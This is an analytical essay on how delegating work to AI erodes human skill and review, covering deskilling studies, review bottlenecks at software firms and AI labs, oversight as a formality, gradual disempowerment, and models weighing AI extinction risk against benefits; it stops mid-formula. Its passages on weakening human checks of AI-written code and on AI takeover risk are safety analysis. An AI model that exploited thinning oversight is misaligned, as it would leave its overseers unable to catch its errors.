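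Three years of data are stronger evidence about slow forgetting than three months. But Okumura and colleagues studied a single centre, and their analysis left out most of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy there. They also excluded examinations by novices, and the Polish study included none, so neither shows how AI affects doctors who are still learning. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports a concern, raised in an editorial, that trainees could come to depend too much on detection aids and that gaps in their skill could stay hidden until they have to work without the aids.

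### Learners who skip the practice

Learners who rely on AI may fail to acquire the skill they are studying. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence of skill loss in experienced doctors, because it comes from randomised experiments.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials. All the students then took a test without AI.

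Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test. A teacher who judged progress by the practice sessions would have wrongly thought that both chatbots were helping students learn.

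The experiment took place at one school and covered a few weeks' material, so it can't show whether the students caught up later. GPT-4 is also an old model, but that may matter less than it seems. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a pooled analysis of many studies, found no significant difference in outcomes between ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger ChatGPT-4. Newer models can also solve more problems, so they can do more of a student's practice for her.

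Working programmers showed a similar pattern. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior software engineers who had to learn Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant for two coding tasks, and half could use only documentation and web search. The AI group then scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with about 65% for the others, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, the skill programmers most need when checking code written by AI.

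Engineer's Codex puts the gap at 0.74 standard deviations, with 26 people in each group. Because the groups were so small, a rough calculation puts the true effect between about 0.2, which is small, and 1.3, which is very large. Participants also took the quiz right after they first used the library, and people often need weeks of use to learn a tool properly. The experiment does show that finishing a task with AI can leave a person knowing less about it. It doesn't prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, as many readers assumed, and Goedecke questions that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?*

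Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or able programmers to begin with. Telling the others to ask questions might therefore not raise their scores by the full difference.

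The same problem of self-selection affects the largest study of programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a shift towards AI-like practice was associated with better results when working without AI. One explanation is that some people use AI to practise more while others use it to avoid practising, and those who reach contests that ban AI are mostly people who practised.

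AI can also teach directly. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found learning gains of 17% with mathematics help written by ChatGPT, compared with about 2% without help. Participants received worked help on set problems, which is more like a textbook with good examples than a chatbot that will do the homework, so the result is compatible with the Turkish one. The experiment measured only immediate gains.

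None of this shows that AI is lowering skills across whole populations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the controlled studies that can measure learning are small, and that the far larger datasets on everyday AI use record only what people produce. For example, a company may know that its junior programmers are shipping more code without knowing whether they are learning to program.

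### When losing a skill matters

Few people miss long division, since calculators are almost never wrong and are easy to replace. A rough estimate also catches most typing mistakes. Someone who expects 19 × 21 to be about 400 will notice if the screen shows 39.9. In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani describes this kind of checking as the difference between offloading and surrender. People who offload a task hand over the work but still judge whether the result is sensible, whereas people who surrender never form a view of their own to compare it with.

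A lost skill matters more when the system can fail and the work can't wait. Bainbridge notes that if a plant is cheap and simple to shut down, it can shut itself down when something goes wrong, and nobody has to take over. An aircraft in flight can't stop. A hospital whose AI scan reader fails can leave routine scans until the next day, but a patient with a suspected stroke needs a reading now. The hospital therefore has to keep enough skilled people to read the urgent scans, which is far fewer than it would need to read them all.

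The loss of skill also matters when people need that skill to judge the system's output, which depends on what other checks they have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes tasks by how hard their results are to verify. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so people can safely use a proof they could never have written. Software is harder to verify because automated tests catch many faults, but somebody has to know what to test for. In a colonoscopy there may be no other check. A patient with a missed adenoma gets the same all-clear as a healthy one, and nobody finds out unless a cancer appears years later.

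Finally, a skill can disappear without anyone forgetting it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. Suppose a hospital has 20 radiologists who trained without AI, with their ages spread evenly over a 30-year career. Half will have retired after 15 years, and all of them after 30. If their replacements have only ever read scans with AI, nobody will be left to teach trainees to read them without it. The hospital may not notice the loss, because the AI keeps its results high.

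A loss that matters can still be worth accepting. Take the Polish result at face value and suppose that regular use of AI costs doctors 6 points of detection when it is off, while AI adds 8 points to their original rate when it is on. If u is the share of examinations done with AI, average detection rises when

8u > 6(1 − u)

which is true when u is above about 43%. A clinic that nearly always has the AI running would find more adenomas overall, despite the deskilling. But the result depends on the 8-point gain, and if Budzyń and colleagues are right that earlier trials overstated it, the clinic would need to use AI more often to break even. With their own figures it never would, since detection with AI was below the original rate.

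### What protects attention and skill

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted simulator training to teach general ways of solving problems instead of set responses.

The two colonoscopy studies provide a rough test of whether regular practice without AI preserves skill, because in both, about half of the examinations after the AI arrived were done without it. Detection stayed steady over three years at one centre but fell within months at the four Polish ones. If the Polish drop was real, regular unaided work is not always enough to prevent a decline. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may remain careless when the AI is off, and would need feedback on what she misses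 as well as practice.

For students, the best-tested remedy is an AI tutor that withholds answers. Bastani and colleagues found that their tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm to test scores but produced no gain over ordinary practice. The result supports using such a tutor instead of an open chatbot, but not replacing exercises with it. The trial took place in supervised classrooms, whereas students working elsewhere can usually open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

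Another remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other designs that make users stop and think, such as a delay before the AI's suggestion appears. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. The experiment measured the quality of decisions, not whether participants kept their skills. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that future colonoscopy studies could try this kind of technique.

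A radiologist could record her own reading of each scan before seeing the machine's. She would get practice on every scan and have her own reading to compare with the machine's, though she might still override the machine when it was right. To save labour, the hospital could instead hide the machine's reading on a random tenth of scans, so a radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year would read about 1,000 unaided. How much practice she needs to stay competent is an open question.

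Hospitals could also keep her alert by planting a few scans with known errors, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays to test their screeners. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Telling the radiologist immediately afterwards that an error was a test should reduce that risk, and would give her feedback that ordinary work seldom provides.

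Unaided scans can also show whether her skill is declining. Okumura and colleagues tracked doctors using cumulative summation, which keeps a running total of results against a target. In a simple version for colonoscopy with a 25% target, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The total stays near zero for a doctor who meets the target, but falls by an average of 5 points per 100 examinations for a doctor who finds adenomas in only 20% of them. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 4 points over 100 examinations and 9 over 400, so it takes several hundred examinations to detect a decline of this size. In the Polish study, the doctors averaged 34 AI-free examinations each after the AI arrived, far too few to tell whether any one of them had got worse.

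## When delegated work outgrows review and becomes hard to take back

Even a radiologist who stays alert and skilled can read only so many scans a day. An organisation that delegates work to AI usually gets more work to check, but no more hours to check it in. Suppose ten reviewers each have six hours a day for reviewing and spend 15 minutes on each item. Together they can check

10 × 6 × 4 = 240 items a day

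If AI doubles output from 240 items to 480, they can check half the items as carefully as before, or check them all in half the time. In general, if R reviewers have h hours each, and they spend t hours on each item in a share s of the total V, then

sVt = Rh

With the same staff and hours, any increase in V must lower s or t. The organisation could hire more reviewers, but their wages would offset part of the savings from delegating.

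Review also limits how much a team gains from AI, which gives managers a further reason to let it shrink. Suppose a software team spends 80% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.8/8 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the time, so the team is about 3.3 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the team would be only five times as fast, a limit computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. To go faster still, the team has to review less or have a machine do it.

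Reviewers who can't check everything can still learn how good the work is by checking a random sample. If a share f of the items is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty item among n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this calculation to plan audits of AI companies. When 5% of items are faulty, a sample of 45 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one, whether the organisation produced 480 items or 48,000. But faulty items outside the sample still get through. A sample of 45 from 480 items would catch only about two of the 24 faulty ones. This may be good enough for form letters, but not for scans.

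### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the code. Developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

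The company's total output of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Machines took over much of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, it now produces 310, and the number with no human review has risen from 11 to about 99. If each reviewer spent as many hours reviewing as before, the time for each reviewed request fell by more than a third. The median request grew from 35 lines to 61.

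Yet He and colleagues found no sign that quality had dropped. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. AI-authored requests also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval, so reviewers weren't just approving AI's work without scrutiny. Perhaps much of the old human review added little to what automated tests and AI reviewers catch.

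This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against a slow decline. A team may undo a change when it breaks something obvious, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and teams rarely undo code because it is hard to maintain. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-authored more often than riskier ones. It was keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may get different results.

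Human review is even rarer in public software projects, where volunteers do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Someone may have read some of this code without leaving a record. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. These findings are compatible if reviewers put more work into the AI code they choose to review and leave much of the rest unreviewed.

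### AI companies' own work

The companies that build AI delegate more to it than most, and an error in their work can end up in the next model. They report their own figures on how much they delegate, and nobody outside has checked most of them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code. But lines are a fair measure of how much a reviewer has to read, and reading them all as closely as before would take about eight times as many hours.

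Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. Its partial answer is an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed code change. The company tested this reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Engineers had already missed those bugs, so the result supports adding an AI reviewer to human ones. But the test left out bugs that people had caught and the AI might have missed, so it isn't evidence for replacing human reviewers.

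Anthropic also estimates AI's share of its research. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Claude is at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work. In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share Claude leads had been under 1% in February, and that the company had used its own models to make the ratings.

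According to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security in September 2026, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Without those interventions, the agents would presumably have failed at many of the tasks. The figure also suggests that staff were paying enough attention to notice problems. However, Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can intervene without understanding the code, for example by telling an agent to try again after a failed test. If the intervention rate falls in future, that could be because the agents have improved or because staff have stopped checking their work.

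Some staff say they have already stopped reviewing models' work themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first one wrote. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These three people can't represent thousands of staff, but their accounts are consistent with the arithmetic.

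### How a check becomes a formality

An organisation that runs short of review time usually keeps the approval step, but the people who approve spend less time on each item. People who take orders can develop a similar habit. Tomašev and colleagues explain that a person who accepts an authority develops what management scholars call a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that they carry out without thinking critically about them. They apply the idea to AI agents. If one agent passes a subtly wrong instruction to a second, which passes it to a third, each may comply because the instruction breaks no rule.

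A reviewer with automation bias has a similar zone of changes that she no longer thinks about. She may still stop a change that deletes the customer database, but miss one that quietly alters how the company measures a model's safety, even though the second could be just as harmful.

When something goes wrong, the reviewer's name is on the approval. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who had little control over an automated system may take the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and its maker. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the public discussion afterward focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them unprepared.

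Laws that require human oversight can create such positions. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote his warning that such policies let agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and "shirk accountability" for the harm. If a benefits office uses AI to decide claims and has a caseworker approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. The office complies with a rule that a person must approve every decision, but her approval does little to protect applicants whom the AI wrongly refuses.

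Adding a person can even reduce an applicant's rights. Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in the European Union's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an agency has an incentive to put a person somewhere in the process. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But an applicant may still struggle to prove how heavily a caseworker relied on the machine.

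Green would require agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This rightly shifts the burden of proof to the agency, because an agency can test its caseworkers on cases with known errors and an applicant can't. It would also rule out some useful systems whose overseers fail the test, unless the agency could justify running them without individual review, which for many low-stakes decisions would be more honest than a 72-second check.

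Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI writing their answers. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until they understood it. If staff failed to understand a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If they failed to understand only 5%, the same chance would take 90 audits. The method therefore needs few audits when the problem is widespread, but is less useful for finding the one neglected project that causes a disaster. It is also untested, and people can understand work thoroughly and still be wrong about it.

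### What happens when institutions need people less

A software company whose staff don't understand its code can usually hire people who could learn it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if most institutions handed their work to AI in the same way. They hypothesize that as AI replaces people in many separate roles, humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI seizes power or malfunctions. The loss could become permanent, and in the worst case people might be unable to get what they need to survive.

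The argument starts with two reasons institutions serve people. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, even when nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even kings and dictators who treated people terribly needed farmers and soldiers.

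**The economy.** Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. If AI becomes cheaper and better at most jobs, companies that keep their staff will lose business to those that don't. Workers also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, and employers have less reason to train them, so people become less competitive even before AI replaces them. As wages shrink, workers account for less of total spending, and companies start serving whoever has the money, such as other companies' AI systems or the owners of AI.

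People might still live well on dividends or state payments while losing their say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

**Culture.** Ideas, stories and customs have so far needed people to create them and pass them on. A custom that ruined everyone who followed it tended to die out with its followers. AI can now write, compose and keep people company, and it could eventually produce most of what people read and watch. Ideas that make people's lives worse could then spread because AI systems repeat them or because they hold people's attention. Whoever runs the systems might also find it easier to change people's views.

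Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, which gives citizens bargaining power. Suppose a country's national income is 100, of which 60 is wages, and the government taxes all income at 30%. It collects 30, including 18 from wages. If AI reduces wages to 10 while total income stays the same, the government still collects 30, but only 3 comes from wages. A general strike would once have cost it at least 18 in tax, but now might cost little more than 3, so the government has less reason to listen to workers. AI could also do the work of officials or soldiers who might have refused the government's orders.

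Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when a state needs its citizens' taxes less. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, but Norway still needs its citizens to work, vote and serve.

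The hypothesis holds that a loss in one of the three areas can weaken people's defences in the others. Voters could tax AI companies to support people without work, but those companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. This is why Kulveit and colleagues don't think making each AI system obey its owner would solve the problem. The owner would still be under pressure to replace people. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

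### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that this account leaves out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also have feedback that slows or reverses change. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may organise, and politicians may compete for their votes. People may reject a technology simply because they feel pushed into it, and some countries may adopt AI while others restrict it. He calls the hypothesis technologically deterministic, meaning that it treats society as something technology acts on.

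Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it does. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The expectation that AI will soon replace most workers could likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before AI can replace them. This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but the alternative he describes includes severe social conflict.

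Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They accept that people might notice the change and try to stop it, but expect economic pressure to undermine the attempt, because those who hold out lose to those who don't. The dispute is then largely about timing. Strikes worked in the past because owners needed the strikers, and governments gave way to protesters partly because they needed people's taxes and cooperation. Resistance is therefore strongest while institutions still depend on people, and may fail if it starts only after most of the work has gone to machines. This makes Jedlička's case persuasive for the early stages but less so for the late ones.

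Another objection is that societies already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, who do well in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners rely on laws that working people uphold, partly because workers expect to be old one day. We don't know whether voting and law would protect people in a society where hardly anyone works, because no such society has existed.

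Gradual disempowerment is a coherent hypothesis, but economic data don't yet show its first step. Labour's share of American income has stayed close to 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. A lasting fall in that share would support the hypothesis, especially if governments also began to raise much less of their revenue from taxes on wages.

Experts take the danger seriously but don't rank it among the worst. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years, including the loss of human agency and autonomy. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. The study counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, cost more than $100 billion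 or did comparable damage to something such as democracy.

The experts did not rate loss of agency among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Their estimate for loss of agency was between 5% and 10%. The five risks above 10% included two that are closer to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe: centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment.

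These numbers are experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, so an expert could accept the whole hypothesis and still give a low figure. But a $100 billion loss is tiny compared with permanent powerlessness, so a high figure wouldn't show that an expert expected anything that extreme.

### Taking the work back

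Delegation is much less dangerous if people can undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it. An organisation can apply the same standard by asking whether it could still do the work with the system switched off, what that would cost, and whether it has ever tried.

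Suppose a hospital once had 20 radiologists who each read 20 scans a day, or 400 in total. It now employs five and lets AI read most scans. If the AI fails, the five radiologists can read 100 scans a day. That covers the urgent scans if 60 of the 400 are urgent, but it leaves 300 unread each day, and after ten working days the backlog is 3,000. The hospital can survive a short failure with a backlog like that. To give up the AI for good, it would have to hire 15 more radiologists, who take years to train.

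The hospital won't know whether these figures are right until it switches the AI off for a day. The five radiologists may have lost speed as well as skill, or the old software may no longer work with the new scanners. Waits would be longer during the drill, but the hospital could replace its estimates with measurements. Financial regulators already require something similar under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Banks and insurers need tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical work.

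Switching the system off doesn't undo what it has already done. Tomašev et al. distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, and argue for stricter limits on the irreversible ones. The hospital can stop the AI from sending all-clears tomorrow, but it still has to find the patients who received a wrong one last year, which it can do only if it kept the scans and recorded which readings nobody checked. He et al. likewise advise companies to keep track of the code that people no longer review. Without that record, a software company that lost its AI tools would not find out which parts nobody understands until they broke.

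An organisation can also lose the power to change a system that works well. Chin and colleagues count being able to reset one's goals as part of being in control. A hospital might decide to accept more false alarms to find more cancers. If only the supplier can adjust the system and the supplier refuses, the hospital is pursuing a goal the supplier chose, however good the system's readings are. The hospital could threaten to leave, but the threat is credible only if it could manage without the system or buy another.

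A technology can fail this test and still be worth adopting. Hospitals were right to adopt electricity even though they can no longer work without it, and they keep and test backup generators in case it fails. For AI, the equivalent could be a contract with a second supplier, which costs far less than keeping 15 spare radiologists. This protects the hospital if the first supplier goes bankrupt or doubles its prices. It gives less protection against a fault that both systems share, in which case only people who can read scans unaided would help.

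A hospital can also pass the test on its own when the hospitals in its region could not all pass at once. Suppose ten hospitals have each cut their radiologists from 20 to five, and each plans to hire 15 if it has to give up AI. If all ten had to give it up together, they would need 150. With 30 qualified radiologists in the region looking for work, only two hospitals could carry out their plans. No hospital would learn this from its own drill, but a regulator could find out by adding up the planned hires.

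## Weighing the benefits of adoption against the risks of going ahead

It takes time to make AI safer and to keep delegated work easy to take back. If AI could save lives, some people it could have saved will die during the delay. A rough calculation shows how much safer the delay must make AI to be worth those deaths.

### A break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which makes 62 million a year. The United Nations put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, so about 0.75% of people die each year. Suppose that an advanced AI system, once it arrives, would prevent a fraction f of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost the lives of 0.75f per cent of people. Suppose also that the system might kill everyone, and that a year's delay lowers the chance of this by d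 percentage points. On average, the delay saves d per cent of people. If only deaths count, it is worth having when

d > 0.75f

If AI would prevent a third of all deaths, delaying it by a year saves lives on balance only if the delay cuts the risk of AI killing everyone by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If AI would prevent all deaths, the cut has to be more than three-quarters of a point. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, that means removing more than 5% of it in the first case and more than 15% in the second. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't justify the delay in either case, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would die because of the delay.

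The fraction f covers only deaths that the delayed system would prevent and that existing AI and ordinary medicine would not. Nobody knows how large it is. New drugs need years of trials, so the system would prevent few deaths at first, but this doesn't much reduce the loss from delay. Delaying the system by a year also delays everything that follows from it, so the world still loses a year of the full benefit, only later.

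The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Years of life.** Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them 15 more years, while the average person has 40 left to lose, the threshold would fall to about 0.28f. If AI also stopped ageing, the old would gain as much as the young, and the threshold would return to 0.75f.
- **Future generations.** Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later, which lowers the threshold.
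- **Harms short of extinction.** AI might kill a tenth of humanity, or leave people alive but powerless, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis describes. A delay that makes these outcomes less likely is worth more than d suggests. But AI might also help to prevent wars and pandemics, and a delay would postpone that help.
- **Use of the delay.** If nobody does useful safety work during the year, d is zero. It could even be negative, for instance if careful developers stop and careless ones catch up.

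### How much risk is economic growth worth?

AI could also make people richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs that benefit against the risk of extinction. The answer depends mostly on how much good extra wealth does people who already live comfortably. Jones measures how good a year of life is with the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where c is consumption per person, with today's American average set at 1. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The curvature γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the function becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is 2, it becomes ū − 1/c. The first doubling then adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and no amount of wealth can raise utility above ū.

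Jones chooses ū to match the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With γ at 2, this makes ū equal to 7. Utility is therefore 6 today and could never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, and few people would accept a large chance of dying for that.

In the first version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year that people use it. Society should keep using it as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times annual consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life starts at six times consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. When γ is 1, it reaches 10 after 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and society has run a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years,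 with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start using AI, because the limit falls to five times consumption and a year of life is already worth more than that.

In the second version, extinction is a single risk that people face when they adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
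|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last column, AI also cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People with γ at 2 or 3 gain little from more wealth but a lot from more years to enjoy what they have. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

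Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, because there is more future to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. The 91% is a poor guide to policy because it comes from a discount rate chosen so that the future with AI is discounted at only 0.05% a year, which makes that future almost infinitely valuable.

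Jones says that his annual risk figures are "completely made up" and that he uses them to see which assumptions matter. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it.

A second paper, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, examines that last option. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual income per head. How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the paper's main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the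 avoidable part. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The 1% risk isn't extreme, since the median AI researcher in a survey he cites put it at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The whole result depends on a guess about how much of the risk a given sum would remove, and it is unclear whether safety research could absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Still, the calculation gives no weight to future generations, so a person can think societies spend too little on AI safety without caring about the distant future.

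### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He rejects the comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

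(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that survivors had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Most people who want a delay would rather launch later, once AI is safer, so Bostrom's second model lets the risk fall over time. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

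| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace, because people soon get most of the benefit of waiting if the risk falls quickly, and get little benefit if it barely falls.

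These waiting times depend heavily on how the model treats death. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. The real figure is 0.75%, because most people die old. For a delay of a few years, the model therefore counts about three times too many deaths. In his formula, people should launch once the remaining risk falls to

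(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

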